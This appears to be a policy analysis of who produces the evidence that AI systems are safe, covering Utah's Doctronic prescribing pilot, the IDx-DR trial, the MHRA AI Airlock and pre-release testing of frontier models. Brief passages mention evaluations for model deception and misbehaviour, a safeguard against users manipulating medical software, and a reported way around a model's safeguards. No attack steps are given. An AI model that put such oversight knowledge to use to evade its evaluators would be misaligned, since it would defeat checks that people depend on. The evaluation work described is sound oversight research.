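It did not publish the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. If the software recommended 180 renewals (72% of 250), the true rate of agreement with the first physician could be from about 86% to 94%. If it recommended 50, the rate could be from about 80% to 96%.

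The percentages can still be combined. Here is what they imply for 1,000 requests, if reviewers who called the software overcautious would have renewed the prescription:

| | First physician would renew | First physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Software passes case to a physician | 87 | 193 |

Doctronic's software and the first physician agree on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or about 85%. A program that approved every request would agree with the physician on 742, or 74%, so much of the software's agreement comes from most renewals being routine. The 65 renewals that the first physician would have held back matter most, because in phase three the software would send most of them straight to the pharmacy. After the second opinion, about 22 of them would still lack a physician's support.

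Oskowitz said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state wrote that it was in no hurry to do so. Patients would benefit from fewer needless referrals, but a change that approves more of the 87 would probably also let through some of the 193. The earlier reviews would then describe an older version of the software, and the contract does not require Doctronic to restart the count after an update. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep," in which a company changes a product after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny.

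### The medical board asks for a suspension

In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and said that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals beforehand. It also argued that each renewal gives a clinician the chance to adjust a dose, catch a side effect or drug interaction, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, the board warned, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

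The state refused the next day. It replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care, and that medical specialists had examined the plan before the launch. It also suggested that the board should have held its discussion in a public meeting.

The state's answer is a good reason not to suspend phase one, when patients had at least as much protection as with an ordinary online renewal. It does not address the board's main worry, which is what happens once physicians stop checking each renewal. The board also had a strong case that it should have been consulted, since the parties signed the contract more than ten weeks before the launch and had enough time to tell the board.

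The state offered to share data with the board, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics." The concordance rate is how often the software and the physicians agree. Other critics argued that it was the wrong measure to rely on.

### Why agreement does not establish safety

On June 25 the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently. It wanted to know whether the software misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse than others. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe and effective.

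The argument holds even though physicians have a professional interest in who may prescribe. The reviewing physicians used the information that the software had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, so they would usually not see anything it had missed. Suppose a patient takes an antidepressant, and another doctor has since diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can make that drug risky. The patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, and it isn't in Surescripts, which records the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If the software recommends a renewal and the physician agrees, the case counts as a success.

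The state's memo lists other facts that may appear only in a full medical record, such as recent laboratory results, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A better test would give the reviewers the full record and measure how often they changed their minds.

The American College of Physicians also raised "automation bias," the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. A reviewer who has just seen 20 sensible recommendations may examine the next one less closely. Reviewers could guard against this by making their own decision before they see the software's.

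The state told the board that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other (the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). This standard is more useful than perfect agreement because good doctors often differ. But applying it requires two physicians to review the same random sample independently. If the state used only the disputed cases, physicians would look less consistent than they are, because at least one physician already had doubts about each of those cases.

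### Comparison with ordinary renewals

The state's best defense of the trial is that ordinary renewals are flawed. Its memo notes that covering clinicians often work through queues of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they cannot see, and Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. Delay also causes harm. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed, though difficulty renewing prescriptions can explain only part of that.

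The state decided not to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people who would benefit most. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and record why any patients refuse.

The memo is less convincing when it argues that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, because it later recommends requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs on the list: the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone and three blood thinners.

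The state has not published an error rate for ordinary renewals in Utah, so even a perfectly measured error rate for Doctronic could not be compared with a human baseline. Outside physicians could grade a mix of renewals from Doctronic and ordinary clinics without knowing which were which. If the clinics did worse, the state would have a much stronger case for phase three than any agreement rate could provide.

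### What outsiders have changed

In the first months, Doctronic did most of the work of producing the evidence. It proposed the measures, ran the service, kept the logs, and employed (and presumably paid) the physicians who judged the results. The state approved the measures and published summaries.

In response to the criticism, the state changed the 250-case rule, removed the two drugs, and objected to Doctronic's terms of service. The terms claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memo recommended deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The state now says that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

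The state has also begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic and plans to have a third party validate the data the company reports. Validation should catch errors in Doctronic's counts, but it would not reveal harms missing from the logs unless the evaluators also contact patients or look at hospital records. The state does not appear to have published any findings from the evaluation as of early December 2026.

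The medical board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the state, which asked for help assessing about 40 new proposals. In its *Call for Reviewers* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also sought outside health professionals to review proposals. The state's advisory group includes Mello, one of the pilot's critics. New proposals will also go to state-approved third-party evaluators, though the state does not specify in its published answers who will hire or pay them.

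### The pilots that followed

Doctronic's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. The state had said that continuing the pilot would require a decision, but it does not appear to have announced one.

The program has grown. A second company, Legion Health, joined in spring 2026 to renew psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's pilot as narrower and more specialized than Doctronic's. In October the state approved three more pilots, covering initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah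 launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

The acne pilot goes furthest, because the software will diagnose patients and choose a drug that no doctor has prescribed for them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health, which runs the pilot, charges from $4.99 a month. The software may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

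Utah's rules for Nolla reflect lessons from the Doctronic pilot. Two physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. To advance, the software must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop," such as a pregnancy. Nolla must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians return to reviewing every prescription.

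Setting a pass mark in advance is a clear improvement, but the state's summary gives no rule for counting agreement when there are two reviewers. Doctronic's agreement rate was 91% or 97% depending on how it was counted, so the rule would determine whether it met a 95% threshold. The state should settle the rule before Nolla's results come in.

The hard-stop requirement has a different weakness, because few patients will trigger a hard stop. If 300 patients included 15 who were pregnant or breastfeeding, software that caught all 15 could still miss nearly one in five such patients in wider use. Waiting for more of these patients would be slow. Without needing Nolla's data, the evaluators could instead submit hundreds of invented patients with known risks, much as the Student Borrower Protection Center did with loan applicants at Upstart.

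## Medical AI devices: the IDx-DR trial and Britain's AI Airlock

Doctronic employed the physicians who judged its software. IDx, a company in Iowa, also paid for the trial of its own product, but outsiders judged whether the software was right, and IDx had no access to the results until the trial ended.

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes vision loss in more than 24,000 Americans each year. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and within seconds, without a physician reading the images, the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. On April 11, 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

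### How the trial worked

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training.

At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. The images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded eye images for major trials. Three readers graded each set of photographs without seeing the software's answer, and the trial treated the majority grade as correct.

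The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| | Correct results | Observed rate | Lower confidence limit | Performance threshold | Rate the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 85% | Below 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 86.5% | 82.5% | Below 77.5% |

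The last two columns are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract compares the sensitivity with the 85% threshold, which could suggest that the trial proved the software catches more than 85% of cases. The formal test was easier, requiring only that the lower confidence limit exceed 75%, and the result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 82%.

The plan provided for too few participants having the disease. Partway through the trial, the statistician, who could not see any results, had the clinics recruit people with higher blood sugar. These people might not be typical, so the plan included a correction, which raised specificity slightly, to 90.7%.

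The accuracy figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The reading center had no complete grade for 40 of them, and the software could not use the images of the other 33. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, which was still enough to pass.

The IDx-DR trial paper also reports that the missing participants did not differ significantly by race. But its figures show that 34 of 265 Black participants are missing (13%), compared with 39 of 627 others (6%). A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. Under the software's label, clinics should retest or refer a patient when the software cannot give a result, so the patient is more likely to face an extra appointment than a missed diagnosis. Still, the trial's evidence about Black patients is less complete than the overall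 figures suggest.

### What the company gave up

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. A regulator relying on that figure would have expected the software to miss three cases in 100, but in the clinics it missed about 13.

The software scored lower in the trial partly because the correct answers came from a reading center, whose pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. In the laboratory test, experts graded the same pictures that the software analyzed, so disease that did not show up in those pictures could not count against it. The trial's novice photographers probably lowered the score too, as they would in ordinary use.

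| Task | Who did it in the IDx-DR trial |
|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | The paper's authors, with advice from the FDA |
| Running the test | Clinic staff and certified photographers, with a contractor, Emmes, managing and auditing the sites |
| Keeping the record | Emmes, the reading center and a second contractor, CCR |
| Analyzing it | A statistical team that followed a plan completed before the analysis |
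| Releasing the results | The authors, in a journal, and the FDA, in its decision summary |
| Paying | IDx |

IDx gave up control of the trial records and the correct diagnoses, but kept its influence over the choice of measure and the publication. Both IDx and Emmes appear among the authors' affiliations. CCR, which had the most unusual role, locked the software before the trial, held the results in escrow and did all the maintenance, because IDx was not allowed to access its own product. IDx therefore could not improve the software during the trial or drop unfavourable cases. Research on drug trials suggests that this kind of control may matter more than who funds the trial.

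The trial did not include a human baseline. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The comparison suggests that the software does at least as well as many specialists, but it is not proof because those studies had different patients. IDx could have tested this by having ophthalmologists examine the same 900 people.

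### How many devices have evidence like this

Most AI devices reach the American market with much less evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 reported a clinical study of the device's performance, 218 stated that there had been none, and 180 did not mention whether there had been one. For 53 devices, or 6%, the summary identified a study as prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled patients and then tested the device on them. The true number may be higher, because 259 summaries reported a study without giving its design.

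The main reason is that about 97% of these devices went through the FDA's 510(k) process, which does not necessarily require a clinical test. The company shows instead that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IDx-DR had no equivalent, so it took the "De Novo" route for new types of device, which only 22 of the 903 devices used. By July 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget.

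A De Novo decision also sets requirements for later products of the same type. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, makers of similar eye software must supply clinical data on sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions. This requirement seems to have kept standards high in the field. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker, but they too compared the software with experts at a reading center.

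### Do untested devices fail more often?

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked which of the same 903 devices their makers later recalled.

| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The odds of recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. About 43%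 of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that better testing might have caught some of the faults.

The gap narrows when researchers adjust for more differences between devices. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study, and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the difference between them. Hardware explains part of the raw gap, since devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing leads to problems and problems lead to recalls, that adjustment hides some of the effect of testing on recalls.

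Recalls are also a crude measure of safety. Neither study adjusted for how much each device was used, which may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. And if software misses a disease and nobody notices, there may be no recall.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures in the study by Lee and colleagues, although the figures came from the FDA's own recall database. The two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents recalls, but they cannot show how many.

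### Judging the company instead of the product

In July 2017, while the IDx-DR trial was finishing, the FDA began piloting a different approach, called Software Precertification (Pre-Cert). The pilot explored whether the FDA could do a lighter review of each product if the company had a good record of developing and monitoring software. In return, the company would keep sharing data on how its products performed in use.

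Nine companies took part. FDA staff appraised how the companies worked, in person or remotely, and gathered 250 possible indicators of quality from them and other sources. These indicators included complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update.

The agency ended the pilot in September 2022. In FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), it gave several legal reasons why it could not go on:

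- It could not make companies supply information that existing law did not already require. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.
- It had limited the pilot to nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act, which also covers NHTSA's crash reports, applies when an agency collects the same information from ten or more.
- It could formally apply the new approach only to De Novo applications, so it had few devices to study.
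- Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised.

The FDA concluded that it needed a new law from Congress. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert had warned the agency of the problem early on.

New powers would not have removed the need to test products. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace a review of clinical performance for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel or high-risk devices. A well-run company can still make software that works badly on some patients. The early appraisals also lacked preset criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

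Appraisals may be more useful than trials for judging how a company will handle updates, because a trial of a single version cannot measure that ability. An FDA official said that companies with good systems for continuous updating could "fix problems faster when they happen," according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*.

### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, which it uses to find out where the rules for medical devices do not fit AI. When the MHRA announced the first participants, it made clear that selection is not a regulatory approval. For the pilot, which ran from spring 2024 to March 2025, the agency chose five of 40 applicants, and four finished. For the second phase, which ended in spring 2026, it chose seven of 51.

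The agency and each company write the test plan together. The company then runs the tests, with advice from the agency, and writes its own case study. In the second phase, only three of the seven products went through such tests. The other four were discussed at workshops with clinicians, regulators, patients and technical experts. Even in the "real-world" tests, the software's output is not used in decisions about patients. An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated how well the second phase was run, not the companies' results.

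The pilot's clearest result came from AutoMedica, whose software answers medical questions using official British guidelines. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the software invented no information when answering 436 questions, while a baseline model invented information 23 times. By the rule of three, the software's true rate of invention could still be as high as 0.7%, compared with about 5% for the baseline. Another project used one language model to judge radiology reports written by another. The MHRA concluded that this could reinforce the models' shared errors instead of catching them.

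The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes how Tortus, whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, tested two safeguards. The first removed invented content and worked in both a virtual test and real conditions. The second was meant to stop people from manipulating the software into going beyond its purpose. It worked well in the virtual test but had no significant effect in real conditions, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software.

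Even with the safeguards on, 20% of the software's real-world notes contained material outside its stated purpose, compared with about 39% when they were off. The improvement may have come mainly from the first safeguard. If Tortus had run only the virtual test, it could have reported an accurate result that gave regulators little information about ordinary use. The company also reported the disappointing real-world result, but it is easier for companies to be candid in the Airlock because no approval depends on the outcome.

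A third product, Octopath, exposed a limit of the method used for IDx-DR, in which human readers set the correct answers. Octopath looks for dividing cells in tissue samples, and it found 32% more of them than pathologists did. A separate staining test suggested that many of the extra cells really were dividing. Had the trial used the IDx-DR method, it would have counted those findings as mistakes.

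The Airlock's effect on the rules has so far been indirect. The second report "does not constitute formal MHRA guidance," according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* page. Its findings go to a national commission that is advising the agency on a new framework for AI in healthcare. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) also warns that the tests are only a snapshot of the companies' wider work. Participants told Woodnewton they valued the program but wanted it to produce clearer guidance.

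The Airlock's closest link to a binding rule concerns updates. Several participants wanted a legal basis for "predetermined change control plans," in which a company agrees in advance which updates it may make without a new review and which tests each must pass. Draft regulations published in 2026 include such plans for devices that an outside body has to assess. The draft appeared while the MHRA was still writing its report, so the Airlock may have supported the idea without being the cause. The program has three more years of funding, and a new Airlock for mental health products opened on November 23, 2026 (MHRA's *AI Airlock*).

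### Testing software that keeps changing

Enrollment in the IDx-DR trial took seven months, and the FDA decided about three months after it received the application. Each participant needed only one visit, so the trial probably cost far less than a large drug trial. The trial could be this quick only because the reading center could determine the correct diagnosis from pictures taken the same day, whereas a lender has to wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay.

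Delay also did harm, since every month without the software left some people with undetected disease. The software's mistakes did relatively little harm. The FDA noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that the software missed. The same delay would be easier to justify for a product whose errors do immediate harm.

A stronger objection is that such trials suit fixed products. The 2017 results apply to the version that CCR locked, and a company that updates its software every month cannot run a seven-month trial for each update. The FDA anticipated this in 2018 by having IDx specify how large a change would require a new application.

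In December 2020 the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, applied to modify IDx-DR. The FDA took 181 days to clear the change, according to 510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR*. According to Innolitics's summary of the application, the company maintained that the modifications did not affect clinical performance and relied on the original trial. In 2023 the company paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two, and this time it ran a new study at eight clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study as preregistered, but the study was registered on March 29, almost four weeks after enrollment began.

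Requiring new patients makes sense when the camera changes, because the software then receives different images. When only the software changes, a cheaper option would be for an outside body to keep the trial's images and the reading center's grades, and test each new version against them. This would also detect small changes that a new trial would miss. If an update missed six of the 173 patients the old version had caught, and caught none of the 25 the old version had missed, sensitivity would fall by three points, too little for another trial of the same size to detect reliably. On the stored images, however, all six differences would go against the new version, which would happen only one time in 64 if the two versions were equally good.

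The company must not see the stored images, or it could tune its software to them. The MHRA likewise wants to keep shared test data separate from the data companies use for development. The outside body would also have to add new images regularly, as patients and equipment change. As another safeguard, Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirming data.

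Regulators have to watch software like Tortus's in use, because its behavior depends on what people say to it and stored images would be little help. Hospitals can do some of this monitoring without relying on the company's logs. In the Airlock pilot, a monitoring system called FAMOS tracked an AI product at two hospitals, covering 180 reports. At one hospital, it showed that clinicians were relying too heavily on the AI, partly because they were tired and short of time.

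## Frontier AI: what governments see before a model is released

When IDx applied to sell its eye software, the FDA had to approve or refuse the application, with a clinical trial to help it decide. The United States, Britain and the European Union have no such procedure for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer tests a new model, decides whether it is safe enough, and publishes a report on release. Governments mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted models from two companies without publishing its evidence.

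A frontier model is also much harder to test than the eye scanner IDx-DR, which had to answer one question about a set of photographs. A single frontier model can write software, give medical advice and attack computer networks, so whoever chooses the tests decides which of these abilities to examine.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from tests that developers run themselves and summarize in a document usually called a system card. Some developers also invite outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, studies how far models can automate AI research, among other things. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for dangerous biological knowledge.

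Two government institutes test models as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside a government ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release, and many other leading developers followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. These arrangements are voluntary, and neither institute can block a model's release.

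| Task | Developer's own tests | Invited evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Developer | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Institute |
| Running the test | Developer | Evaluator, with the access it gets | Institute, with the access it gets |
| Keeping the record | Developer | Usually the evaluator | Institute |
| Analyzing it | Developer | Evaluator, sometimes the developer | Institute |
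| Releasing the results | Developer | Evaluator, usually after company review | Institute, if it publishes |
| Paying | Developer | Developer, donors or both | Taxpayers |

An institute can do all of this itself once it has a model, but the developer decides when it gets one. UK AISI received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before the model's public release. It also reported testing a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would misbehave when given the chance.

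### One report in two versions

A developer's public report can differ from what the company tells its evaluators. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's own research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

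METR, which read the private version, used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public wording was defensible, but it gave the impression that the speed-up was further below the threshold than the evidence supported.

Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An official who had only the public report would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

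### The terms that evaluators accept

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the terms that developers offered outside evaluators for their leading models of 2025. Much of its information, including some of the evidence about the evaluators' independence, came from the developers' own answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Who could publish |
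|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions, through an online interface | Not given | Evaluator, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without refusal training or filters | 2–3 weeks | Evaluator, with approval for pre-release findings |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary model with filters off | 3–5 weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Version without refusal training or filters | Over 5 weeks | Evaluator, after company review |
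| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without refusal training or filters | Not given | Evaluator, without approval after release |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the comparison found no mention of outside testing.

A tester's access to a model determines what the test can measure. A model with its filters on may refuse a dangerous request, but this does not show whether it could have carried the request out. Testers can measure that ability by removing the filters and the refusal training. A regulator needs results with and without these safeguards, because people do find ways around them.

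Confidentiality protects the evaluators as well as the company. A developer that could read their questions could train the next version to answer them. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they did not log or keep the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs, though Google DeepMind's evaluators shared some by agreement. Anthropic used similar settings, and OpenAI offered them on request where technically feasible.

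The terms on publication varied most. OpenAI's evaluators could publish freely after the release if they tested the released model, but they needed approval to publish anything from the confidential period before it. OpenAI also had the final say over what its system card included about their work. Google DeepMind kept more control. It paid outside evaluators, whom it did not name, to run the tests, but the company did most of the analysis. Its own experts rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports, and only the company released the results.

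A review timed to a model's public release can come too late, because a model that can attack networks or speed up research may do harm inside the company before then. OpenAI deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff before outside tests had finished, while xAI and Z.ai reported finishing their outside tests before wide internal deployment.

### More access, more redactions

Anthropic's terms changed during 2026, and METR's work there shows how access and publication can conflict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

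METR's second project went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

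METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR had kept the right to reveal whether redactions affected its findings, so the report discloses the redactions and lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers move faster, which is fair. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence that it describes as open to several interpretations.

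A government could avoid this problem by reading the full version in confidence, as NHTSA does with crash reports. Officials could use METR's list of missing evidence to decide what to ask for, though they would need legal authority or the company's consent to obtain that evidence.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The November assessment demonstrated that denying a company a veto over conclusions is a weaker protection than denying it the right to redact.

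Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. The research on drug trials suggests that the first question is whether Accenture can publish results that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) does not answer this question, and concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

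Independence alone would not solve every problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

### Washington's framework and the June restrictions

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Thirty days is longer than OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before it released GPT-5, but less than half the time METR spent on its research at Anthropic.

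The framework is officially voluntary. A legal analysis in Just Security pointed out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would allow it. The analysis argued that courts would quickly stop the government from requiring permits without such a statute.

But the government already had export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing.

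The legal basis looks weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that export law fits poorly, partly because a model's future answers do not exist yet, so nobody has released them. The Commerce Department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. But in May 2025 the department had rescinded the rule that was to create a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

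OpenAI faced pressure next. On June 26 it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted, government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government reportedly finished the framework in early August, after both restrictions, but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

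| Decision | Evidence on the public record |
|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 12 | Apparently a report from Amazon of a way around the safeguards |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6, June 26 | Apparently none |
| Anthropic restores its models, July 1 | Apparently none |
| Government completes the framework, August | Text unpublished |

Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is the source for the Amazon report, which it hedges with "apparently." It criticizes the June 12 decision as arbitrary because no formal tests or agreed thresholds supported it. A single report of this kind can show that safeguards fail, but not how often they fail or whether competing models do any better. A crash report without mileage or a human baseline has the same limits.

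The government may have had better evidence that it could not disclose. A report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, so officials have good reason to keep some evidence secret. They could still have published what kind of test they used, what result would have been acceptable and what changed before July 1. This would have helped answer the suspicion, which Transformer raised, that the government acted because of its poor relations with Anthropic.

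Conner lists other basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that a standard set in advance can help both the regulator and the company, but this requires that the company know the standard. It is also unclear whether a developer in the framework may share its model with foreign governments. If not, AISI could lose its early access to American models.

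The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Joe Allen, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release details in early November.

Some critics of the framework want less government control. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool, and favors a proposal for developers to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law, and would give the government evidence but no power to block a release. Britain has roughly this arrangement with AISI.

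### What European and state law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside tests. Signing it is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

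Signatories assess their models for systemic risks and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified independent evaluators assess each model, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Because there are few qualified evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal.

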